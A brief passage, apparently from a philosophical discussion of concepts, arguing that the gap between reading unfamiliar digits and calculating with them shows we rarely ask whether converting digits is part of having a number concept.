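The gap between reading unfamiliar digits and calculating with them may be an example of such a pattern. We expect a person who can read the digits to convert them and then do the sum, so we rarely need to ask whether converting them is part of having the concept.
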